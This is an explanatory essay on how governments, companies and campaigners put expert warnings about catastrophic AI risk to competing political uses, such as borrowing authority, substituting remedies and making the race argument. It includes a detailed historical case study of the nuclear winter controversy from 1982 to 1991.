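# How expert warnings about AI risk are used by competing political narratives

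## What an expert warning claims, and how others put it to use

Since the 2010s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe. An expert warning is a public statement by people with relevant expertise that a serious harm is possible or likely. The warnings about AI concern catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. Many concern existential risk, the part of catastrophic risk that includes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Governments, companies, political parties and campaigners have cited these warnings in efforts to slow AI down, speed it up, regulate it, block regulation and discredit the people who warn. Earlier scientific warnings, about nuclear winter and climate change, were used in similarly conflicting ways.

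A political narrative is an account of who is to blame, what is at stake and what to do about it, told to win support. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how such narratives shape government decisions on AI, distinguishes three camps. Existential-risk proponents fear disaster from AI that matches or exceeds human ability, and they call for technical safety research and worldwide containment. Opponents often call them "doomers", a usually hostile label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. Accelerationists see AI as a leap forward for civilisation and regulation as a threat to innovation and national advantage. Critical scholars reject both pictures of the future as speculation and point to present surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. They also put forward the distraction thesis, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already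 does. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) includes strain on power grids, depleted water, the taking of data and creative work, and invasive surveillance among these harms.

### The four parts of a warning

A complete warning has four parts: a factual claim about what could happen, a probability, a judgement of how bad the outcome would be, and a remedy. For example, an invented researcher, Dr Ames, might include all four by writing that AI systems could escape human control within ten years, that the chance of this is about one in ten, that millions of people might die, and that governments should therefore make companies test their systems before release.

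The factual claim, the probability and the judgement of harm correspond to a standard definition in risk analysis. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk through three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The risk is the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and measure of damage. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because multiplication can make a rare disaster look the same as a frequent minor accident.

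They also distinguish frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which they use to mean a degree of confidence. They calibrate that confidence with a lottery. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. Nobody has a frequency for AI catastrophe, so Ames's "one in ten" describes a state of knowledge, and a colleague who knows different things can honestly give another number.

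A list of scenarios does not include a remedy. Kaplan and Garrick faced this problem in the dispute over a large American study of nuclear reactor accidents. Critics objected that any list of possible accidents must be incomplete, and concluded that nobody should build reactors. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that such lists are incomplete but argued that the conclusion did not follow, because the alternatives to building reactors also have dangers that no list fully covers. So do a pause in AI development, a licensing system and a national crash programme. Each needs its own risk analysis, and expertise in how AI systems work covers only part of that analysis.

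Most warnings leave at least one part open. The best-known one, a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, gave neither a probability nor a specific policy. Spoken arguments also leave things out. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argued about the effects of AI between 2018 and March 2026. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their forecasts (95%) and their facts (91%), but left 42.5% of their value judgements unspoken. The sample includes optimists as well as people who warn, and conversation is looser than a signed letter, so the percentages do not apply to written warnings, though they do indicate where gaps tend to fall. Listeners fill in a missing probability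 themselves, and politicians can present a policy already in their party's programme as the remedy when a warning doesn't name one.

### Appropriation and its recurring moves

Appropriation means citing a warning, or its authors' authority, to support a conclusion the authors did not draw. Appropriation in this sense may be honest or dishonest, and it may be justified. It differs from fair citation, which reports what the experts concluded along with their qualifications, and from misquotation, which changes what they said. "Ames puts the chance at one in ten and wants testing" is fair citation. "Ames says AI will kill us all" is misquotation. "Ames puts the chance at one in ten, so our country should build it first" is appropriation, although everything it reports about Ames is true.

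Others have good reasons to draw their own conclusions from Ames's warning. Ames may know a great deal about neural networks but little about treaties or industrial policy, and an economist who accepts the danger may see a better way to reduce it. People who draw their own conclusions are at fault only if they let their audience believe that Ames endorses them.

Five moves recur in political arguments over expert warnings. All the examples below are invented.

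| Move | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing authority | Lends the expert's standing to a claim the expert never made | "Scientists like Dr Ames have raised the alarm, so Parliament must pass my bill." |
| Substituting a remedy | Keeps the danger and changes the policy | "Ames says millions could die, so the state should own the AI companies." |
| Attributing a motive | Explains the warning by the interests of the person who gives it | "Ames advises a testing firm. Of course she wants tests." |
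| Redirecting the fear to a rival | Keeps the danger and places it abroad | "Ames has shown how dangerous this is, so our enemies must not get it first." |
| Recruiting dissenting experts | Turns disagreement among experts into a case for inaction | "Two professors think Ames is wrong, so there is nothing to legislate about." |

People who invoke experts' authority usually leave out some detail. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, give the example of UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who cited the 2023 statement less than two weeks after its release to support plans for global AI governance. In their reading, Guterres presented it as the uniform view of experts and left out deep divisions among them. The words they quote accurately attribute the alarm to the technology's developers but don't mention experts who disagreed.

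When listeners cannot check a claim about AI for themselves, the speaker's interests are evidence of how far to trust the claim, but not evidence about AI itself. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, divided those who fear AI into naive ideologues and "self-interested opportunists", meaning chief executives who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. Andreessen's own firm invests in AI companies, so his interests are also relevant to how far to trust him.

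People who make the race argument redirect the fear to a rival, saying that their own country must develop AI first because it is so powerful or dangerous. They need not distort the warning to do so. Fisher and Severini trace the underlying idea to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who wrote in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build machines of superhuman intelligence, because there was so much to gain. An expert who tries to frighten governments into caution by stressing how powerful such machines would be also tells them how much they could gain by building them first.

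Anyone who wants a dissenting expert can find a sincere one. Koçak and colleagues compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk among the podcast guests with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. Of the root disagreements, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, and 11% about values. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers the danger overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers advanced AI uncontrollable in the long run, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. This kind of dispute leaves the probability uncertain but doesn't make it low, and the case for inaction depends on treating an uncertain probability as a low one.

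Who gets called an expert also matters. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of AI coverage in the *New York Times* in which 67% of quotations came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. Reporters tended to describe the company sources as experts and the others as sceptics.

### Regulatory capture, Baptists and bootleggers

Accusations about motive often allege regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that established firms support strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. In the AI version, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) endorses a warning, and the government responds with licences and compliance procedures that the lab can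 afford but a start-up cannot. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* makes this argument but adds that the effect depends on how legislators design the rules. A threshold that only the largest models cross would burden the frontier labs and hardly anyone else.

The idea of an alliance between the alarmed and the self-interested comes from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, an American economist, joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that his side would succeed in removing them. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. Regulators are content too, since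 the law is easy to administer. The name "Baptists and bootleggers" therefore refers to a coalition in which moral campaigners and profit-seekers back the same rule for different reasons.

Yandle found the pattern wherever the "solution" to a public concern also moves money from one group to another. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, a 1999 essay, he described the original theory as perhaps novel but crude, and noted that economists and legal scholars had since applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, applies the theory to AI and casts "AI safety advocates" as the Baptists.

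The theory helps explain why a rule passes, but it does not show that the rule is bad or that the Baptists are wrong about drink. One person can also play both roles. The head of a frontier lab, for example, may sincerely fear the technology and also profit from the rule. Opponents of a rule can form the same kind of coalition, with believers in free inquiry or national strength as the Baptists and companies that want no oversight as the bootleggers.

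*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test for capture, under which industry influence must have produced a policy that goes against the public interest. Influence alone is not enough, because regulators need technical knowledge that the companies hold. That dependence also makes AI policy prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to dominant firms with a stake in the answer.

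By this test, rules that are too weak count as capture as much as rules that are too strict. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in American AI policy, who worried mainly about absent or weak regulation and about rules that overemphasise one goal at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 described companies steering the agenda, including by promoting narratives against regulation. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of practices that enable capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake; fear of catastrophe was not among these three. Birhane and colleagues do not offer the count as a measure of how much capture occurs, and coders looking for capture in press reports will find some. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations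 of capture, particularly those from companies that stand to gain.

### Credibility and usefulness

Political use can change a warning's credibility, which is whether people believe the expert, and its usefulness, which is whether the warning changes a decision for good reasons. Here, a decision-maker acts for good reasons when the decision depends on the warning's content, so that different evidence or different odds would have led to a different decision.

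Fisher and Severini observe that people without technical training rely on metaphors, folk theories and elite cues to make sense of AI. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that tells followers what position to take. For example, a voter may find Ames credible because the party leader praised her, without weighing anything she wrote. Fisher and Severini add that technical knowledge of present systems cannot settle what future ones will do. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent scientists to have warned about AI, who attributed the split between optimists and pessimists largely to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

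A warning's credibility and its usefulness can change independently. Attributing a motive to the expert attacks credibility directly. Substituting a different remedy, or redirecting the fear to a rival, depends on the audience still believing the expert. These tactics may even raise the expert's public standing while the resulting policy makes the danger worse.

Researchers who study how governments use evidence have long doubted that it leads directly to decisions. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) classifies the uses of research, drawing on the work of the policy scholar Carol Weiss. Use is instrumental when officials apply research to a decision and conceptual when research changes how they think about a problem. It is tactical when they use research to support or attack a proposal, and symbolic when they collect it with no intention of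 taking it seriously. Scientists often complain about tactical use, but the Council argues that opponents find it harder to ignore an argument based on evidence, so even a contest of "my science versus your science" makes room for science over time. Weiss was less confident about ideas that reach officials indirectly, and warned that simplification and distortion could turn enlightenment into "endarkenment". Tactical use of Ames's warning could therefore serve the public or harm it, depending partly on whether anyone checks what she wrote.

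### How the same risk figures can support opposite policies

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, two rival countries are developing advanced AI. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 15% if the home country races, and 20% if only the home country slows down, perhaps because a less careful developer then builds advanced AI first.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival slows down when the home country does. The risk from slowing down, in per cent, is then

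5*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 − 15*q*.

The risk from slowing down is below the 15% risk from racing only if *q* is greater than one third. An official who puts *q* at 60% calculates an 11% risk from slowing down, and so favours slowing down. An official who puts *q* at 10% calculates 18.5%, and so favours racing. Both accept the same three risk figures, and both can quote the experts accurately. They disagree about the rival government, a subject on which AI researchers have no special authority.

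A more alarming warning will not necessarily change the officials' minds. If new evidence doubles all three figures, to 10%, 30% and 40%, the threshold is still one third, and each official has more reason to keep the same policy. To change their minds, evidence would have to change the size of the differences between the figures relative to each other. If racing carried a risk of only 10%, with the other two original figures unchanged, the rival would have to be more than two-thirds likely to slow down for slowing down to be the safer choice. If slowing down alone were no riskier than racing, the home country could slow down without adding to the risk, whatever the rival did.

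The model leaves out the benefits of AI and harms short of catastrophe. It combines different catastrophes into one number, so that a loss of control over AI counts the same as domination by the rival, though people may fear one much more than the other. It has only two countries and two speeds, with no inspections, no treaty, and no chance to slow down for a year, watch the rival and reconsider. It also treats the percentages as known. Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number was not enough to communicate a risk, and would have asked for a range of possible values and some statement of confidence in each.

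The most serious omission may be that *q* is not fixed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that forecasts of AI catastrophe neglect how people react to forecasts, and cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and bring it down. Similarly, a government that announces that its rival will never slow down, and races accordingly, gives the rival a reason to race, so the race argument helps cause what it predicts. Verification and diplomacy could push *q* the other way.

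### An early forecast about the political use of doubt

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered how people might exploit uncertainty about the risk from superintelligence. The term refers to AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the question better, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim. His model for politicised scepticism was the tobacco industry's campaign, from the 1950s onwards, to present the link between smoking and cancer as unresolved so that governments would not regulate. The distinction depends on intention, which outsiders can rarely observe, and Baum acknowledged that one statement may have both aims.

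In 2018 Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism about superintelligence. Some AI researchers seemed to play the subject down to protect their field, which had lost funding in earlier decades after grand predictions failed. Some technology executives expressed doubts that suited companies wary of regulation. He saw no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks. A survey of 45 projects aiming at human-level general AI had found only two that dismissed the risks.

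He still expected such scepticism to be very effective if anyone organised it. Many of the experts best able to judge the danger are the people who would build the technology, as if tobacco growers were also the scientists who study whether it causes cancer. Computer science already had many sincere sceptics, so a campaign would not need to pay for them. The uncertainty would be hard to remove because no one can safely test whether a catastrophe would happen. Some of the companies with the most at stake also ran the search engines and social networks people use to follow the debate.

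Baum left open whether the sceptics were right, and allowed that politicised doubt might do some good if it prevented a harmful regulation. He also noted that companies could instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluting firms advertise their care for the environment.

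## Nuclear winter, 1982 to 1991

A nuclear winter is a long period of cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Scientists published the first estimates of the cooling in 1983, when the United States and the Soviet Union together held nearly 50,000 nuclear weapons. Disarmament campaigners soon cited the estimates as a reason to get rid of most of these weapons. The Pentagon cited them as a reason to keep a strong nuclear force, and the Soviet government cited them in support of its own arms control proposals.

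### How smoke could cool the planet

In 1982 the editors of *Ambio*, an environmental journal, asked the Dutch atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. According to Brian Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988), a study of the politics of the controversy, Crutzen and an American colleague, John Birks, first ran computer models of the ozone layer. They found no great loss of ozone, because the superpowers had replaced their largest bombs with greater numbers of smaller ones. They then considered smoke, and quick calculations indicated that it could absorb enough sunlight to cause "twilight at noon".

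*Nuclear winter*, published in *Science* in December 1983, estimated temperatures, which Crutzen and Birks had not done. It was written by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, and is usually called TTAPS, after their initials. Sagan, an astronomer, was by then one of the best-known scientists in America because of his television series *Cosmos*.

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, breaks the process into steps. Heat from the explosions sets cities on fire, and the smoke contains soot, which absorbs sunlight well. Hot air carries the smoke upwards while rain washes some of it out. Sunlight then heats the remaining soot and can lift it into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. Rain hardly reaches it there, so it stays for a long time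 and spreads around the world. The soot blocks sunlight from the ground but lets much of the ground's own heat escape to space, so the surface cools.

The amount of smoke is the product of the area burned, the weight of material burned per square metre, and the share of that material that becomes smoke. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, gave values for the main TTAPS scenario. In inner cities, fires burn 12,000 square kilometres at 100 kilograms per square metre, and 1.1% of the material becomes smoke, producing 13 million tonnes. In suburbs, they burn 230,000 square kilometres at 15 kilograms per square metre, and 3.6% becomes smoke, adding 124 million tonnes.

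Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at about 100 million tonnes. The total of 137 million is above that, but halving each of the three factors would reduce the total to 17 million. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), a paper in *Nature*, reported that published estimates of such factors varied so much that the effects on climate could be either comparatively minor or massive.

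Thicker smoke has a greater optical depth, τ, and the fraction of an overhead beam of light that passes straight through it is e^(−τ). An optical depth of 1 lets through 37% of the beam, 2 lets through 14%, and 4 lets through 2%. TTAPS calculated that 100 megatons of explosions over cities (equivalent to 100 million tons of TNT, and less than 1% of the world's strategic arsenal at the time) could produce an average optical depth above 2 across the hemisphere for weeks.

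### The TTAPS scenarios and the milder models that followed

TTAPS worked through several dozen imaginary wars, including these four:

| Scenario | Yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry | Predicted effect in the Northern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: military targets and cities | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% | Land at about −23 °C after three weeks, and below freezing for about three months |
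| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | Land below freezing for about two months |
| Military targets only, with no fires | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% | A temporary fall of roughly 10 °C or more, from dust alone |
| Severe: military targets and cities | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% | Daylight at about 0.1% of normal, with a year or more to full recovery |

The war against cities had one-fiftieth of the baseline war's explosive power but nearly as severe an effect. *Nuclear Winter*, a critical article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason* in May 1985, explained why. Smoke from cities causes most of the early cooling, and the baseline war had only about twice as many explosions over cities. TTAPS also assumed that 3.3% of the burned material in inner cities became smoke in the smaller war, compared with 1.1% in the baseline war.

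The TTAPS model was one-dimensional: it simulated the movement of smoke, light and heat up and down but not across the globe. It spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start and had no winds to carry warmth from the oceans to the land. Sagan acknowledged this and estimated that a three-dimensional model might reduce the cooling by some 30%, for example from 40 °C to 30 °C, but he left out the correction "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out effects that might prolong the cold, such as the slower removal of smoke from smoke-heated air.

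Three-dimensional models reduced the estimated cooling by more than he expected. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists who had worked on the problem from early on, reassessed it in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986). According to Martin, they concluded that "nuclear autumn" described the likely effects better, but denied that this meant rejecting the basic points about nuclear winter. In a television report that December, included in a documentary by the news organisation Retro Report, Thompson said that nothing in the simulations suggested that human extinction was a real possibility. Scouras and colleagues report that by the early 1990s, improved models gave average temperature drops of 10 to 20 °C over land.

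These milder figures undermined the claim about extinction much more than the claim about famine. Sagan had written that a temperature drop of 12 to 15 °C alone would eliminate wheat and corn production in the United States. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that much of the public still concluded that the whole concern was exaggerated.

### Publicity before publication

Sagan announced the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October 1983. More than 10 million Americans received the issue, with the cover line "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?", according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. A two-day conference opened in Washington the next day, Halloween. Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, quotes Sagan telling the audience that he wished his subject were "only a ghost story".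 *Science* published the study on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article.

According to *Reason*, the conference organisers hired a public relations firm in April, and the campaign eventually cost $100,000. The magazine argued that paying for publicity before publication was closer to stock-market manipulation than to honest inquiry. However, almost 100 scientists had examined the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April, and *Science* had already accepted the paper when Sagan went to *Parade*. Because of the early publicity, though, other scientists had to respond to the headlines before they could read the published calculations.

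The organisers said the conference would discuss science, not policy. Martin reproduces an exchange in which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a country that launched a successful first strike would be committing suicide. Sagan replied that this was a policy question. When Nader pressed him, he said that "Nation A" would very probably kill itself by attacking "Nation B", even if Nation B never fired back. Martin thinks scientists gain from keeping the two subjects formally apart, because they have authority on the atmosphere but would be newcomers arguing with specialists on nuclear strategy.

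### Sagan's threshold

In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan stopped separating the science from policy. He estimated that it would take roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads to trigger the climatic catastrophe. The superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, meaning those intended for each other's homelands. He concluded that the world should cut its arsenals by more than 90%, so that no accident, miscalculation or madness among leaders could cause a nuclear winter. He thought the remaining weapons would still deter an attack.

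The possibility of extinction made the case more urgent for Sagan. He calculated that if the population stayed constant, people lived about 100 years and the species lasted another ten million years, some 500 trillion people were yet to be born. By that measure, he wrote, extinction was a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. On this reasoning, even a small probability of extinction can outweigh everything else. Later models made extinction look much less likely, so they weakened this part of his argument most.

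Sagan knew that others might use the same science to support different policies. He predicted calls for small, accurate warheads that would burrow into the ground and destroy missile silos without starting many fires. He objected that an enemy would see them as ideal weapons for a surprise attack. He also considered whether governments might move their missiles into cities and forests, so that any attack on them would cause a nuclear winter, or whether a minor nuclear power might build enough weapons to cause one itself, to make larger powers take it seriously.

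### Deterrence and missile defence

Disarmament campaigners and some politicians took up nuclear winter at once. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic congressman, said in a television interview shown by Retro Report that the United States should build fewer weapons. Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess the science and its implications. In its 1985 report, the Pentagon accepted that the effect was possible, but said this would "only strengthen the basic imperative of US national security policy", which was to prevent nuclear war. It rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders without a strong American force, because nobody could know how they would behave in a crisis.

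Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, argued about the report before two House subcommittees on 14 March 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* describes the hearing. Sagan complained that the Pentagon had used the science to justify its policy rather than to reconsider it, and said he would give the report a D, or perhaps a C minus, as student work. Perle said he had heard no science from Sagan, only "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement", and that he wouldn't even give it an F. He said an effective deterrent was the best assurance against a nuclear winter.

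Perle had accepted the danger but proposed a different remedy. He didn't have to misstate any of the science, because TTAPS had calculated the effects of a nuclear war, not its likelihood. Climate models couldn't settle whether a strong nuclear force made war less likely, as Perle believed, or whether large arsenals left everyone exposed to human and technical failure, as Sagan believed.

They also disagreed about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for defences against nuclear missiles, known as "Star Wars". Scouras and colleagues note that Reagan cited nuclear winter in its favour. Reason argued that even an imperfect defence could drastically reduce the damage to the climate. Sagan thought that 5 to 30% of attacking missiles would get through even by optimistic estimates. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads, 5% would be 500, which he thought was enough to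 reach the threshold.

His objection holds only if there is a threshold. If cooling increases gradually with the amount of smoke, a defence that stops half the warheads does some good, and so does a treaty that removes half of them. Martin reports that later researchers discounted or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold. That weakened Sagan's climatic argument against missile defence and his reason for choosing a particular arsenal size, but not his objections about cost and feasibility.

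Reason drew other conclusions that Sagan opposed. It called for military planners to target military sites instead of cities, and for newer weapons, fallout shelters and food reserves. The same article argued that TTAPS had exaggerated the danger, perhaps overstating the amount of smoke tenfold. In Australia, according to Martin, the climate scientist Barrie Pittock used nuclear winter to argue against the country's alliance with the United States. The government used it to defend the alliance, arguing that because a nuclear winter would affect everyone, Australia would gain nothing by removing American bases to avoid becoming a target.

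### Soviet uses and the claim about the KGB

The official Soviet position was that scientists had adequately proved nuclear winter and that it would be a disaster for all humankind. Soviet officials cited nuclear winter to argue against the American concept of a limited nuclear war. Scouras and colleagues quote Leon Goure, a political scientist who testified to Congress in 1984, as saying that Soviet sources drew only one policy conclusion, that the United States should agree to all Soviet arms control proposals. Goure saw no public sign that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet military doctrine or civil defence.

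Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues for organising "independent confirmations" of the catastrophe. American defence analysts found that these were not very independent, because Soviet scientists had adapted an old American model of the atmosphere and taken their worst-case assumptions from Crutzen and Birks and from TTAPS. The analysts worked for one side in the Cold War, but a borrowed model with borrowed assumptions is still weak confirmation. Perle used the same suspicion to reject Sagan's proposal for a joint research team, saying that Soviet scientists tainted their findings with politics. Congress nevertheless passed a law requiring the government to discuss joint studies with the Soviet Union.

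Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000, later went further, claiming that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had created the story of nuclear winter to stop the United States from deploying Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. He was repeating what others had told him. The documented history contradicts him on the origin of the idea, since Crutzen and Birks began studying smoke through their own work on ozone, and TTAPS added the temperature estimates. The Pentagon complained in 1985 that the Soviets were mirroring "our own technical analysis" back to the United States, which suggests that it did not think the theory came from Moscow. There is much better evidence that the Soviet state promoted the idea after Western scientists had published it. Whether the KGB in particular had a large part in this is harder to establish from Tretyakov's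 account alone.

### The charge of politics dressed as science

Some scientists objected to how the advocates presented the theory. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes George Rathjens of MIT, who called it "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. It also quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. Supporters of missile defence, including the newly founded George C. Marshall Institute, had their own reasons to welcome such criticism.

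Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, went furthest. In *The National Interest* and the *Wall Street Journal* he argued that the authors of TTAPS had chosen assumptions to get the result they wanted, had sidestepped peer review, and had advertised conjecture as fact. He supported this with scathing remarks from prominent scientists. Martin wrote to them to ask whether the quotations were right:

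- Freeman Dyson, whom Seitz quoted as calling TTAPS "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", did not believe that he had said it, but could not prove it.
- Richard Feynman could not remember whether his quotation was exact.
- Victor Weisskopf did not remember calling the science "terrible". He thought that he might have called it unreliable, and still held that view.
- Jonathan Katz, who had called nuclear winter "humbug", confirmed his words.

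The TTAPS scientists were not scrupulous either. Seitz had also claimed that Kosta Tsipis of MIT heard a Soviet scientist call such models useless. The TTAPS scientists wrote to the *Wall Street Journal* that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". Tsipis wrote in a memo that the Soviet scientist did make a critical remark, but about one-dimensional models. Tsipis and Sagan had agreed to simplify this for newspaper readers, and the published letter simplified it further. Turco also dismissed Seitz as a stock investment consultant "now dabbling in atmospheric physics", which Martin found partly inaccurate. Seitz and his opponents both borrowed or attacked authority in a dispute that few readers could judge for themselves.

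Martin thought Seitz's point about politics had merit but applied to both sides. He found that the advocates' assumptions leaned towards the worst case. TTAPS gave no detailed military reasons for its scenarios, and the one for a war against cities used 1,000 bombs aimed to burn a great deal. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 co-authors raised the possibility of human extinction in a companion paper. They relied on the severe 10,000-megaton scenario, applied land temperatures to the whole globe, and never explained how everyone would die. Martin's counterexample was Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power and enough sheep to help a modest population through a failed harvest.

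The critics also had leanings. Some compared nuclear smoke with volcanic dust, though soot absorbs far more sunlight. They built no models of their own and mostly listed uncertainties in other people's. Martin traced part of the disagreement to the burden of proof. The advocates thought it was enough to show that a catastrophe might happen, while the critics wanted to know the most likely outcome. Many participants had taken similar positions in earlier environmental disputes. Ehrlich had long warned of ecological disaster, and the physicist Fred Singer had disputed the danger that supersonic aircraft posed to the ozone layer.

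Martin recommended that readers know this context and look harder at the assumptions it might have influenced, but he did not infer from it that the theory was false. He added that political and military aims had shaped decades of weapons research far more openly.

### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Sagan warned on American television that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of southern Asia. He compared the possible effect with that of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which cooled the world by about 1 °C and led to a "year without a summer". Singer, who appeared with him, predicted that the smoke would stay low and rain would wash it out within days.

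Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire. The smoke darkened the sky at midday and cooled the surface around the Persian Gulf by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not damage harvests in Asia. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan counted the forecast among his mistakes.

The failed prediction showed that even a very large amount of smoke does not necessarily rise far. The fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate oil fires do not produce the single violent updraught of a burning city. But opponents now had a public example of a confident warning from Sagan that had turned out wrong, on a question closely related to the one that had made him controversial.

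### Whether the warning changed policy

The historian Paul Rubinson complains that most of his colleagues have dismissed nuclear winter as a political movement. He argues that it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons despite the quarrels about it, and that it also found an audience in the Soviet Union. There is good evidence that it affected the debate. Congress held several hearings on nuclear winter, made the Pentagon report on it and then asked the Pentagon to redo the work. In February 1985, in remarks that Retro Report reproduces, Reagan referred to nuclear winter and to reputable scientists who said that nobody could win a nuclear war.

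Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, gave the strongest testimony. In a 2000 interview he said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Smithsonian magazine reports that he had mentioned Sagan as an influence when he met Reagan in 1988. Martin noted the same year that some Soviet scientists close to Gorbachev seemed to be using nuclear winter to influence Soviet disarmament proposals. Gorbachev had other reasons to want arms control, including the cost of the arms race, and politicians can describe their past motives too favorably. Still, his statements are consistent with one another and with what Martin observed at the time.

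*Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, a Physics Today article by scientists in the field, says that Reagan and Gorbachev recognised the environmental danger and devised treaties to reduce their arsenals. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that nuclear winter significantly affected those decisions. The treaty the two leaders signed in 1987 eliminated one class of missiles and left both countries' arsenals far above Sagan's threshold.

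Martin was more sceptical than Rubinson about what the warning had achieved. Most peace activists, and much of the public, already believed that nuclear war would kill nearly everyone, so the prospect of nuclear winter gave them little reason to change their minds. Governments interpreted the theory in the way that least disturbed their existing policies. Martin also questioned an assumption, shared by Sagan and many military experts, that the case for disarmament grows stronger as the predicted effects of war grow worse. He argued that blast, heat and fallout were already reason enough to try to avoid nuclear war, and that the dispute over climate distracted people from how to do so.

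Both accounts can be largely right. Nuclear winter changed what politicians talked about and probably added to Gorbachev's alarm, but no government adopted Sagan's remedy. When the estimates of cooling fell in the mid-1980s, the Pentagon and the peace movement kept their policies, which suggests that neither had based them on the estimates.

### The science since 2007

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when scientists began to model a war between India and Pakistan. As Scouras and colleagues recount, the first of these studies found that the war would cool the world by an average of 1.25 °C for years and reduce precipitation by 10%. The same group then used a modern climate model to simulate the much larger amount of smoke that Cold War researchers had expected from a superpower war. In that simulation, the world cooled by 7 to 8 °C and precipitation fell by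 45%. These global averages include the slow-cooling oceans, so they are not directly comparable with the TTAPS figures for land.

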